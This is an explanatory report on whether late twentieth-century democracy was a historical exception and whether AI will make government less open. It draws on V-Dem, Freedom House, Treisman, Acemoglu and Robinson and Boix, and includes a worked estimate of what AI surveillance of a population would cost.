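# Was the late twentieth-century democratic order an exception, and will AI make government less open?

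## The two questions and how democracy is measured

Democracy is a system in which most adults choose their rulers, directly or indirectly, in free and fairly counted elections. By that definition, democracy is young. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, writing in the magazine Asterisk, counts five electoral democracies in 1900 and 90 in 2022. More than half of that growth came after 1975. Some writers conclude that the democratic order of the late twentieth century was a historical exception, and some of them expect artificial intelligence to end it.

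That conclusion and that expectation answer different questions. The first is whether late twentieth-century democracy depended on circumstances that seldom occur and may not last. The second is whether AI pushes governments to be less open. In this report, a government is open if its people can inspect, criticise and replace their rulers.

The answer to the historical question does not by itself settle the one about AI. Mass literacy is also a late exception in human history, but nobody concludes from this that it is about to vanish, and democracy could be just as safe. Even if historians showed that self-government was common for thousands of years, a machine that let a ruler watch everybody would still threaten it. The historical question bears on the one about AI only if AI changes the conditions that made democracy possible.

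### Kinds of government

A country is an electoral democracy if its elections are free and fair and parties and the press can operate, as in Ghana. A liberal democracy, such as Denmark, also has courts, a legislature and civil liberties that limit the executive. Both labels come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), a research group at the University of Gothenburg that publishes a yearly report. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues) sorts the world's countries into four types.

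The other two types are autocracies, systems whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Many autocracies still hold elections. Nord and colleagues call Russia an electoral autocracy because it holds them, and China a closed autocracy because it has no multiparty elections for its executive.

Totalitarianism is autocracy that tries to control nearly all of social and private life. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1991) distinguished fascism from older dictatorships partly by this ambition, and also by its mass following, ideology and party organisation. North Korea is the usual present-day example of totalitarianism, although V-Dem has no separate category for such states and classifies North Korea as a closed autocracy.

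Countries also change type, or become more or less democratic within a type. Autocratization is a substantial move away from democracy, whatever the starting point, so a dictatorship can autocratize by becoming harsher. When it happens in a democracy, political scientists also call it backsliding.

### The record since 1800

At the end of the eighteenth century, no country met the definition of a democracy. Our World in Data's *Democracy*, which uses V-Dem's four regime types, finds that only the United Kingdom and the United States chose their leaders in multiparty elections in 1789. They had 22 million people between them, and both count as electoral autocracies.

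Working men gained the vote through large, sudden extensions of the franchise. In France before 1848, about 0.5 per cent of the population could vote, and King Louis-Philippe refused a proposal to raise that to 0.8 per cent while rioting spread through Paris. He fled, and the provisional government called an election in which nearly all men could vote. Disraeli's Reform Act of 1867 enfranchised part of the British working class, Bismarck embraced universal male suffrage in 1871, and Giovanni Giolitti widened the Italian franchise in 1912 while sending conscripts to conquer Libya. Treisman, who describes these cases in Asterisk, found that most such changes involved little planning. Mistakes by the ruler contributed to about 74 per cent of the democratisations he studied.

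Women usually got the vote later than men. They gained it in New Zealand in 1893, in France in 1944, and in Swiss national elections only in 1971. Anyone who counts democracies has to decide how to classify a country where only men can vote. The Lexical Index, a dataset by Svend-Erik Skaaning and colleagues that appears in Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy*, puts such countries in a separate category, "male democracies", one step below full democracies.

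Later writers still use Huntington's division of this history into three waves of democratisation, with a reversal after each of the first two. The first wave ran from the 1820s, when the United States extended the vote to a large part of its male population, until 1926, and produced some 29 democracies. A reversal began with Mussolini's rise to power in 1922 and reduced the number to 12 by 1942. (The dates overlap because some countries were still democratising when others had begun to move away from democracy.) The Allied victory in the Second World War started a second wave, which peaked at 36 democracies in 1962, before coups and emergency decrees brought the number down to 30 by 1975. The third wave began in Portugal in 1974, and by 1990 at least 30 countries had become democracies, about doubling the total.

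Decolonisation complicates the count because it created dozens of new states after 1945. India began its independence as a democracy, while Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria had military coups during the second reversal. When the total grows, the number of democracies can rise while their share of the world's countries falls, as happened between the first crest and the second.

Huntington thought that Soviet control had been the main obstacle to democracy in Eastern Europe, and once Moscow withdrew it in 1989, the change spread fast. He also noticed that the third wave was largely a return to democracy, since 23 of the 30 countries that democratised between 1974 and 1990 had some earlier experience of it. Hardly any of the remaining autocracies had such experience.

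He thought the wave could end. Several of its causes, including pressure from Washington and the Catholic Church, seemed to him weak or exhausted by 1990, and he wrote that social scientists could not tell whether the world was early in a long wave or near the end of a short one. He mentioned several new forms of dictatorship that might bring a third reversal. One was a technocratic "electronic dictatorship", whose rulers would hold power by manipulating information and the media, though he did not think it highly probable. A third reversal has since come, but researchers disagree about how deep it is.

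### How the indices work

Much of the argument about exceptions and reversals rests on numbers that depend on definitions. According to Asterisk, counts of democratisations since 1800 range from 51 to 183, depending on the list used. The three measures cited most often are V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity.

V-Dem's researchers start from five components, each scored from 0 to 1: whether voters choose the officials who govern (E), how clean the elections are (C), freedom of association (A), the share of people with the vote (S), and freedom of expression (X). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, combine them into an Electoral Democracy Index:

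Electoral score = ½ (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

Half of the score comes from multiplying the components, so a low value for any component lowers the product, and a zero makes it zero. The other half is a weighted sum, in which strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. If a country is perfect except that only men, half the adults, can vote, the product is 0.5 and the weighted sum is about 0.94, so the country scores 0.72. If instead everyone can vote but the elections are wholly fraudulent, the product is zero and the score is 0.375.

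The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), the figure that V-Dem's yearly reports mostly use, combines this electoral score with a liberal one. The liberal score (L) is the average of three things: equality before the law and individual liberty, the courts' power to constrain the executive, and the legislature's power to do so. The formula is

LDI = 0.25 Q + 0.25 L + 0.5 (Q × L)

where Q is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585. The exponent looks arbitrary but has a simple origin. The researchers wanted a country that only just counts as an electoral democracy, with an electoral score of 0.5, to get an LDI of exactly 0.5 if its liberal institutions were perfect. One consequence is that neither half counts for much alone. Flawless elections with no limits on the executive earn 0.25, and so would flawless courts and liberties with no electoral democracy at all.

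Some of the inputs are facts that a research assistant can look up, such as the legal extent of the suffrage, but most are judgements. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) includes freedom from torture, media self-censorship, and whether the government complies with its high court. Someone who knows the country has to judge whether its legislature investigates the executive in practice, because the statutes show only whether it may. The LDI is therefore an expert-coded measure, built from the judgements of country specialists rather than from counts of observable events.

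Experts differ in knowledge and strictness, so one may call a country "somewhat free" when another would call it "mostly free". According to the V-Dem Institute's *V-Dem Methodology*, typically five experts rate each country for each year, and some also rate invented countries or several real ones. These overlapping ratings help a statistical model estimate how reliable each expert is and how each uses the scale. The model then produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. This method corrects for differences between experts better than it would correct for a shift in mood that they all shared. The project recalculates the whole series every year, so a country's score for 1985 can change in 2026.

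Freedom House, an American organisation, uses a simpler scheme. In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), its analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for up to 40 points on political rights and 60 on civil liberties. The two totals determine whether the country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026) requires an electoral democracy to score at least 20 points for political rights, 30 for civil liberties and 7 for its electoral process. The first edition covered 1972, according to Freedom House, so the series includes the third wave but no earlier period.

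Polity, which begins in 1800, scores countries from −10 to +10 on how they select their executives, what limits those executives face, and how open political competition is. It gives little weight to who may vote, so the United States gets near-perfect scores for long periods when most of its adults could not. The series stops in 2018, as Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) points out, so it can't be used to study the present decline. The choice of index matters a good deal for the historical question, because a measure that overlooks suffrage makes democracy look older and more common than one that considers whether women could vote.

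### Countries or people

The measured history of world democracy depends on how one averages countries' scores, even if everyone uses the same index and agrees on every score. A hypothetical world of three countries, each with an LDI score in two years, illustrates this.

| | Population | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallland | 10 million | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Midland | 40 million | 0.5 | 0.6 |
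| Bigland | 150 million | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average by country | | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Average by population | | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The country average, which is the sum of the three scores divided by three, rises. The population average, which weights each score by the country's share of the world's 200 million people, falls because three-quarters of them live in Bigland. A third observer might call any country at 0.5 or above a democracy. That observer would find two democracies in each year and report no change, although the number of people living in a democracy had dropped from 190 million to 50 million.

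Real data show much the same pattern. On the LDI, the country average peaked in 2012 and the population average in 2003. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, and gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. That reasoning is sound if the question is how many people live in freedom, but weaker if the question is how well democracy survives as a form of government, because each country is then something like a separate trial, and weighting by population lets India and China decide most of the result. The claim that democracy was an exception is mainly about the second question, so the country figures deserve more attention there than they get in the headlines of the yearly reports.

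### What AI brings in

Only a few AI abilities matter much to whether government is open. Facial recognition software can identify people in a crowd without an informer. Systems that read text at scale can search everybody's messages for a security service or a leaked archive for a newspaper. Systems that persuade can help a ruling party spread propaganda or help an opposition that can't afford a campaign. If AI does paid work, a government may come to depend less on its population's labour and taxes, and if AI operates weapons, a ruler may no longer need soldiers who could refuse to fire.

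Writers who start from these abilities have reached four main views. The first is that mass democracy rested on temporary conditions, chiefly rulers' need for large numbers of workers and soldiers, and that AI may remove those conditions. The second is that AI favours the surveillance state, because it lets autocrats watch and censor a whole population cheaply enough to stop opposition before it forms. The third is that AI will strengthen citizens and weaken autocrats by giving ordinary people knowledge and organising power that only governments and large firms used to have. The fourth is that institutions decide the outcome, so the same AI system will affect a country with independent courts and a free press differently from one without them.

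## The view that mass democracy rested on temporary conditions

Rulers seldom give up power willingly, so the spread of the vote needs an explanation. The structural view is that governments needed factory workers and soldiers, so ordinary people could ask for political rights in return.

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that the success of liberal ideals in the twentieth century "depended on unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral". In his account, the people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but had no political power, while many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 could vote but feared that the economy no longer needed them. Harari thinks irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation, since people without jobs have no labour to withhold in a strike.

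In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel reviewed the research on why democracies arose and found three practical reasons for rulers to share power. Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, which made the demands of poor voters less frightening. Wars required soldiers and taxes, and industry required educated workers. He studied transitions that rulers started or assisted and left out revolutions, partly because peaceful transitions last longer. That choice favours his conclusion, because rulers who took part in a reform are the most likely to have had a reason for it.

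### Why an elite would extend the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned the idea into a formal model, which they developed at length in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005). The model has two groups, a rich elite that rules and a poorer majority. The majority would like to tax the elite and share out the proceeds, so it wants democracy and the elite does not.

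The majority can usually do nothing about this because its members cannot coordinate. Occasionally, an economic crisis or other shock brings crowds into the streets and makes revolution possible. The elite can then use force, promise the crowds money, or give them the vote.

The public has good reason not to believe a promise of money, even though making one looks like the elite's cheapest option. The elite is under threat only while the crowds are out, and both sides know in advance that it can stop paying once they go home. The vote solves this problem by giving control over taxes to the people who will receive the money. They no longer have to rely on the elite's word or organise a new uprising every time a payment fails to arrive.

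Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier paper, *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), gave another reason why small concessions can fail. The public may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and full democracy. In the later model, the elite may also be able to avoid both by enfranchising only the middle class, if that class is leading the unrest or the poor can't organise without it.

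Industrialisation matters in this model because it changes what people stand to gain or lose from each option. Peasants can divide up a landowner's estate and go on farming it, but a crowd that divides up a car factory can't go on making cars. Factory owners can also move their money abroad, which Von Knebel, drawing on the political scientist Carles Boix, argues limits how heavily a democracy can tax them. They also benefit from some of the taxes they pay, because public schools train their workers. Repression becomes harder, because city crowds are easier to organise than scattered villagers and a strike in one industry can stop several others.

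### A worked example

In this invented example, all figures are totals over twenty years. An elite earns 100. If it extends the vote, the new voters will tax away 25. If it represses the public instead, it will lose 40 to police wages, strikes and damage. It would lose everything in a successful revolution.

Suppose also that the crowds would go home in return for a payment of 1 a year for twenty years. The elite would prefer this bargain to either the vote or repression, because it would keep 80. But once the crowds have gone home, the elite has no reason to pay more than the first instalment. The promise of 20 is therefore worth only 1 to the public, which refuses it. The elite must then choose between the vote and repression, and the vote leaves it with more.

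Now suppose that automation doubles the cost of democracy and makes repression cheap.

| | Industrial economy | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Elite's income | 100 | 100 |
| Taxes under democracy | 25 | 50 |
| Cost of repression | 40 | 5 |
| Elite keeps if it extends the vote | 75 | 50 |
| Elite keeps if it represses | 60 | 95 |
| What the elite does | Extends the vote | Represses |

The elite extends the vote whenever taxes would cost it less than repression. With taxes at 25 and repression at 40, it would repress instead if the cost of repression fell below 25 or taxes rose above 40, even if the other stayed the same. A smaller change, such as a fall in the cost of repression from 40 to 30, would not alter its decision.

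Each change depends on assumptions about automation. Taxes rise in the example because people who cannot earn a living need more from the state, and because the elite no longer benefits from educating them. Repression becomes easy because strikes no longer stop production, and because machines can do the work of police officers who might have refused orders. This requires machines to replace nearly all workers and most of the police. If the economy still needed a third of the workforce, a general strike would still cause large economic losses.

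The model also assumes that the elite acts as a single group and always prefers more money. An elite that automation had made ten times richer might not risk a civil war to save a small part of its fortune.

The example also starts from a dictatorship, where the elite decides whether to grant the vote. In an existing democracy, the elite would first have to take power. In the automated economy, a dictatorship would save the elite 45, so a coup that cost more than that would not be worth attempting. The example therefore gives more reason to worry about countries that have yet to democratise than about established democracies, unless automation also makes coups cheaper.

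Von Knebel holds the structural view but thinks it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. He points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because unarmed people can also bring down a government by stopping work and filling the capital. Von Knebel puts more weight on foreign wars, for which rulers needed their own people as soldiers.

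### Soldiers and the vote

A state with a small army can hire its soldiers. If it needs millions, paying them a market wage would require ruinous taxes, so it conscripts them. Conscription works better if people think it is legitimate, and a government can make it look fairer by giving conscripts the vote.

When did states start to need armies of that size? Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are their averages for years in which a great power was at war:

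| Century | Size of the armed forces | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until 1900 they grew roughly in line with population. Then the average share of the population serving in the military doubled, mostly because of the two world wars.

Onorato and colleagues attribute the change mainly to railways, which could carry food and ammunition to soldiers. Before the railway, armies lived largely off the land they marched through, and Napoleon's had to keep moving or starve. France made the first significant military use of trains in its Italian campaign of 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime forces were on average about two million larger than their own earlier forces. The researchers found no such jump after 1789, although many historians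 credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Universal conscription also came late. Until 1872, a Frenchman with money could pay someone else to serve for him.

The era of the mass army also seems to have ended. Onorato and colleagues chose 1970 as the year when cruise missiles became a practical weapon, and found that mobilisation afterwards fell back to about its level before 1859. That estimate is less secure, because the great powers have fought few wars since then. The broader result still supports the idea of a temporary condition, since technology made armies of millions possible and useful for about a century and then made them less useful.

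But the researchers measured armies, not democracy, and the structural view fits the dates poorly. More than half of the growth in the number of democracies since 1900 came after 1975, when the mass army was already in decline. If rulers shared power mainly because they needed soldiers, those decades should have been bad for democracy. Someone who holds the view can reply that rulers still needed workers. That may be true, but then the military half of the argument explains only the earlier growth of democracy.

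Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and the vote directly. They looked at countries where some men still could not vote, from 1817 to 2000, and found 47 occasions on which a government extended the vote to men of lower social classes. From these they estimated the chance of an extension in any given year:

| | Peace | War |
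|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The difference between 1.5 and 2.3 per cent could easily be due to chance. The wartime figure differs clearly from the other three, and the difference remained when the researchers allowed for income, urbanisation, inequality and oil revenue.

Ingesson and colleagues also tried to find out why conscription has this effect. Governments might give conscripts the vote in return for risking their lives, or because they fear an army that puts weapons in the hands of large numbers of ordinary men. If fear were the reason, reform should be most likely just after a war, when the soldiers come home, and it should include other democratic changes besides the vote. They found neither pattern, so reward is the better explanation. As a further check, they looked for an effect of conscription on reforms that gave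 the vote only to women, whom hardly any state conscripted, and found none.

Their other results limit how much the mass army can explain. Conscription neither made dictatorships more likely to become democracies nor protected democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Bismarck's Germany had conscription and gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, but its chancellor did not answer to the parliament they elected.

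If robots replace conscripts, one historical route to a wider male franchise will close. The loss is limited because nearly every country already lets all adults vote, at least on paper. The fear that automated armies would destroy existing democracies therefore needs another basis, such as the worry that machines, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse to fire on a crowd.

### The valley between industry and automation

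Some people who hold the structural view picture the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation. Before industrialisation, rulers lived off land and had much to lose from redistribution. After automation, machines will do the work. Democracy grows between the two because only then does the elite have little to fear from voters and much to fear from refusing them. On this view, dictatorship can return without anyone planning it, because the incentives that favoured democracy fade as work and war are automated.

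The picture of a valley is useful but somewhat misleading, because its two sides differ. Agrarian rulers needed people to plough the fields, and lords who lost their peasants to plague or flight became poor. Yet most peasants never got a vote, so being needed can't have been enough to win them one. People also had to be able to withhold their work together, and they had to be hard to force to work. A lord could compel a serf to plough more easily than a factory owner could compel an engineer to think. Automation would put the public in a new position, because rulers would no longer need its work.

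Von Knebel describes five ways AI could weaken democracy. The main one is the loss of bargaining power. States would need fewer soldiers and employers fewer educated workers, so there would be less reason to give those groups a say. He also expects AI to widen inequality, which would give the rich more to lose from democracy, as the worked example assumes.

The remaining channels concern autocrats themselves. AI could help them process information and make decisions, which Soviet central planners did badly (Harari makes a similar argument about centralised data). It could give more power to those with the fewest scruples about using it. It could also give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely.

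Von Knebel distinguishes the causes that produced democracies from those that helped them survive. He credits democracies with better economic performance, success in war and better decisions in a crisis, and cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues which found that democratisation raised income per head by about 20 per cent. If AI does most of the inventing and planning, he sees no particular reason why democracies should keep these advantages. He admits that the evidence is thin, because modern democracy is so young.

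Some of what he reports also points the other way. A shortage of skilled people still limits AI development, and countries compete to attract them. Autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside the state, which would make the public more dangerous to rulers and give rulers a reason to appease it again. He notes that terrorists would get these weapons too. Von Knebel thinks the most stable future autocracies might resemble the Gulf states, which use oil money to fund services that keep their citizens content. People could then live comfortably but have no means of removing their rulers.

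### Rulers who made mistakes

The structural argument assumes that rulers gave up power because they calculated that they should. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, checked this against 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800. Drawing on more than 2,000 sources, he summarised each episode and rated how well the evidence fitted the main theories of deliberate choice.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits a case only if mass protesters made economic demands and the rulers responded by giving them political rights. Redistribution should then have followed and the protesters gone home, without the rich soon taking back what they had given. Treisman found that this probably or very probably happened in only about 5 per cent of cases, most clearly in South Africa in 1994. The theory that rulers extend rights to motivate soldiers also fitted about 5 per cent. Five theories of deliberate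 choice together covered 29 per cent, and the one that fitted the most cases was that deadlocked groups had reached a compromise.

Historians mention popular unrest in at least three-quarters of the cases. But as Treisman explains in Asterisk, in almost half of those the protesters overthrew the ruler instead of striking a deal with him, and his successors brought in democracy. In many others the protests were about a lost war, a stolen election or ethnic identity. Some protesters wanted less redistribution, because a left-wing dictator had been taking their property.

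Treisman's own explanation is that most rulers were trying to keep power and made mistakes, meaning choices that gave the regime a worse chance of survival than another available choice. Augusto Pinochet called a plebiscite in Chile believing he would win. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, started a war over the Falkland Islands and lost. Mikhail Gorbachev meant his reforms to reinvigorate the Communist Party.

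Mistakes are easy to see in hindsight, and Treisman may have found them because he was looking for them. As a check, a research assistant classified 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing his results, and both attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes. About two-thirds of the rulers who made one mistake made at least one more, so most of his classifications would stand even if one mistake were discounted. A bigger problem is that he studied only cases in which democracy emerged. Rulers who kept power may have made just as many mistakes.

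His percentages look more damaging to the structural view than they are. Kings and emperors must have blundered throughout history, and when one lost his throne, another monarch usually took it. Mistakes alone therefore can't explain why so many led to democracy after 1800 and so few before. Treisman largely agrees. He thinks economic development and a favourable international climate decide whether a ruler's mistake ends in democracy, and that in poor countries it is more likely to produce another dictator. His evidence is strong against the idea that elites granted democracy after careful calculation, but much weaker against the idea that industrial society made it possible.

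The theories of deliberate choice also fit somewhat better in the first wave, although even then none of them fits more than a fifth of the cases. By the third wave, the arguments about redistribution and war almost never fit. If rulers ever bargained directly with the public because they needed its support, they did so mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

If most democracies began with a ruler's error, AI could make new democracies less common by preventing such errors. In 10 to 15 per cent of Treisman's cases, depending on how he defined democratisation, the ruler failed to use surveillance, censorship or force that would probably have weakened the opposition. Better monitoring might have saved some of those regimes. In 19 to 30 per cent of cases, the ruler needlessly alienated the army or security services. Alienating them would matter less if machines did their work.

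Other mistakes had little to do with a lack of information. Mali's dictator Moussa Traoré accused his ministers of "panicking for nothing" when they warned him of unrest, and he was overthrown. A ruler who ignores his ministers may also ignore a computer, or have it designed to agree with him. On Treisman's account, then, AI could make dictatorships last longer even if rulers still needed every worker they had, but it could leave these regimes as fragile as before if vanity is the main problem.

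### Great powers that carried democracy abroad

Another rival explanation is that other countries become democratic when democracies win great wars or dominate the world, but not when autocracies dominate. In *Democracy, Development and the International System*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2011) argues that great powers care how their smaller allies are governed. Between 1815 and 1848, the Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia put down liberal uprisings in Naples, Piedmont and elsewhere, partly to keep democratic ideas from spreading to their own subjects.

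Boix expects a dominant democracy to prefer democratic allies, but only when the risk is low enough. If it has a powerful rival, it may support a friendly dictator in a poor allied country, because an election there might bring a hostile revolutionary party to power. The United States did this in much of Latin America during the Cold War. It was more willing to support democracy in richer countries, where democracy was likely to be stable, as it did in South Korea in 1987. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had much less to fear from elections abroad.

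To test this, Boix first had to settle whether rising income makes countries more democratic. Rich countries are more often democracies than poor ones, which seems to support the idea that industrial development causes democracy. But Acemoglu and colleagues reported in *Income and Democracy* (2008) that, in the post-war data, growing richer did not make countries more democratic. The link between income and democracy disappeared when they compared each country with its own past. They suggested that some societies had set out centuries ago on a path that led to both wealth and democracy.

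Boix replied that the post-war period is the wrong one to study, because most rich countries were already democracies when it began and could hardly become more democratic. He also compared countries with their own past, but used data from 1820 to 2000, and found that doubling a country's income raised its democracy score by about 0.2 in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on transitions to democracy levelled off at about $10,000 per head, but above that level extra income still made existing democracies less likely to break down.

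The effect of income also depended heavily on who dominated the world. When all the great powers were democracies, as in the 1920s and after 1991, a rise in income from $1,000 to $12,000 per head went with a gain of about 0.5 in a country's score. During the Cold War the same rise went with a gain of only about 0.15, and under the Holy Alliance income made no difference. Between the world wars, three-quarters of countries with incomes above $3,000 were democracies. During the Cold War fewer than half were, and after the Soviet Union fell the share rose quickly to about 60 per cent.

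Boix's results give the structural view some of its best support, because they tie democracy to economic development over two centuries. They also show that development was not enough, since countries with similar incomes had different governments depending on the great powers of the day. Income per head also does not measure how much an elite needs its workers. The two rose together in the industrial age, so we cannot tell from Boix's figures which of them mattered. In an automated economy, income could rise while the need for workers fell.

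Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* applies a similar idea to fascism and communism as well as democracy. He argues that sudden rises and falls of great powers produce waves of political change in other countries. A victor may impose its system by force, as the United States did in Japan after 1945. The shock may also change what local politicians stand to gain, or make the winning system look like the one that works.

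Reviewers in a roundtable for H-Diplo/ISSF asked whether domestic change might sometimes cause international shifts rather than result from them. The Soviet Union did not lose a major war before it collapsed, and domestic reform may have caused its collapse. This objection connects Gunitsky's explanation with Treisman's. If Gorbachev's reforms were a mistake, one ruler's error helped create the international conditions in which dozens of countries democratised.

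Like the structural view, the great-power explanation holds that late twentieth-century democracy depended on a temporary condition, in this case American dominance. Its forecast about AI is therefore different, and depends mainly on which countries gain military and economic power from AI and whether the strongest of them are democracies. A democracy with a secure lead could keep supporting elections abroad even if its allies' economies needed few workers. A close contest between democratic and autocratic powers would be worse for democracy, because each side would have a reason to support loyal governments of any kind, as in the Cold War. If an autocracy came out ahead, Boix's account of the Holy Alliance suggests that even rich countries would find it hard to democratise.

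However, foreign support cannot explain why the United States and Britain widened their franchises in the nineteenth century, because no democratic superpower existed then to encourage them. Their democracy must have had domestic causes. If those causes included the need for workers, automation could weaken democracy in the countries that have done the most to spread it.

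## The view that AI favours surveillance states

A ruler who depends on his people's work can still refuse them the vote if he can stop them from organising. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model extends the vote only when crowds make revolution possible, so a government that keeps crowds from forming never has to bargain. Writers who expect AI to favour surveillance states think it will make it easy to keep crowds from forming. Their argument applies to present-day economies, because it doesn't require machines to replace workers first.

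### How surveillance could prevent revolt

Secret police have always had to choose whom to watch, because an officer had to read each letter or listen to each call. Software that can process text, speech and faces removes much of that limit. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) thought it plausible that anyone able to collect data on people's searches, emails and movements would soon be able to infer their intentions and social networks.

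A government that knows these networks can act early. Suppose 100 people are angry enough to protest. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. If the first goes into the street, the other 99 follow. If the police detain the second beforehand, the first protests alone and the other 98 stay at home. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently.

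Early action need not be violent. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, preferred methods that *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) calls "silent". It ruined dissidents' reputations with partly true stories, kept students out of university and blocked employees' promotions.

Surveillance also affects people whom the police never approach. East Germans knew that a friend or colleague might be an informer, so many avoided talking about politics outside very small groups. When everyone hides their discontent, each unhappy person may believe that hardly anyone else shares it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others share their discontent.

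AI might also change what people believe. Harari expects bots to identify a person's fears and hatreds and use them to promote a politician or an ideology, so that elections could continue while voters lost real control. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over several years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. His evidence is that some people have already fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them. Those cases show that chatbots can strongly affect some users, but not that a government could choose what most citizens think. The argument about propaganda is therefore more speculative than the one about monitoring.

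### The cost of reading everything

The Stasi needed an enormous workforce. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to BStU, the agency that took charge of its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts East Germany's population at 16 million, or one employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informer for every 85. Lichter and colleagues give lower figures for the 1980s, about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers.

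Even this workforce could not read all the post. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, describes how officers in postal uniforms worked in secret rooms at the country's 15 main sorting offices. They checked the outside of every letter and picked out those that looked suspicious or bore a name on their search lists. Other officers steamed these open and copied them, and usually had twelve hours to return them. The Stasi's postal department had 2,192 officers in October 1989.

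A language model could read every message that a population of the same size writes. The amount of text and the prices in the estimate below are assumptions, and the prices are round numbers meant to represent a small commercial model. Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word.

| | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Population | 16 million |
| Words each person writes per day | 2,000 |
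| Tokens the model reads per person per day, with instructions | 3,000 |
| Tokens the model writes about each person per day | 100 |
| Price per million tokens | $1 to read, $5 to write |
| Cost per day | $56,000 |
| Cost per year | about $20 million, or $1.28 per person |

Reading the same text would take about 267,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day with no days off. That is nearly as many as the Stasi's employees and informers combined. If each were paid $40,000 a year, they would cost $10.7 billion a year, about 500 times as much as the model.

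The conclusion does not depend much on the exact assumptions, because a modern state of 16 million people could also afford to use a more expensive model or process more text. Using a model ten times as expensive would cost about $200 million a year. Processing ten times as much text, which might be enough to include most of what people say aloud, would cost about $180 million, plus the expense of recording and transcribing the speech.

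However, the estimate covers only reading the messages. The government must first obtain them, which is easy if local companies carry them unencrypted. It is hard if only the sender and recipient can decrypt them, because the government would have to ban encrypted apps or break into people's phones. It would also need officers to investigate the people the model flagged.

Many of those people would be innocent. Suppose one person in 1,000 is an active opponent, and the model finds 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 14,400 opponents and about 160,000 other people, so only one suspect in twelve would be an opponent. Harari describes an error of this kind from 2017, when a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning" in Arabic beside a photograph of himself with a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security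 forces arrested him before they discovered the mistake.

False alarms on this scale would be intolerable in a country with independent courts, but they might not stop a dictator. If each suspect took ten hours to investigate, about 1,100 officers could work through the list in a year. Even a new list of the same length every month would need only about 13,000 officers, a seventh of the Stasi's full-time staff. The mistakes could still hurt the government, though. People keep quiet because they expect silence to protect them, and if the system often punished loyal citizens, they would have less reason to stay loyal.

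### Whether central control is an advantage

Harari sees democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process so much information fast enough to make good decisions. He considers this one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

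Harari thinks AI may reverse democracies' advantage because machine learning improves with more data. A government that ignored privacy could put everything about a billion people into one database, while a democracy might have only partial records on a million. If that government also made everyone hand over their DNA and medical records, it would gain what he calls an immense advantage in genetics and medical research. *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also suggests that authoritarian governments may find it easier to gather data, and advises democracies to invest in methods that need less of it.

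The economist Friedrich Hayek had given a deeper reason why central planning is weak in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy uses belongs to particular people in particular places, such as a shipper who knows which vessel has spare room this week. They may never write it down, and it may be out of date before a ministry can act on it. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less, although most never learn why.

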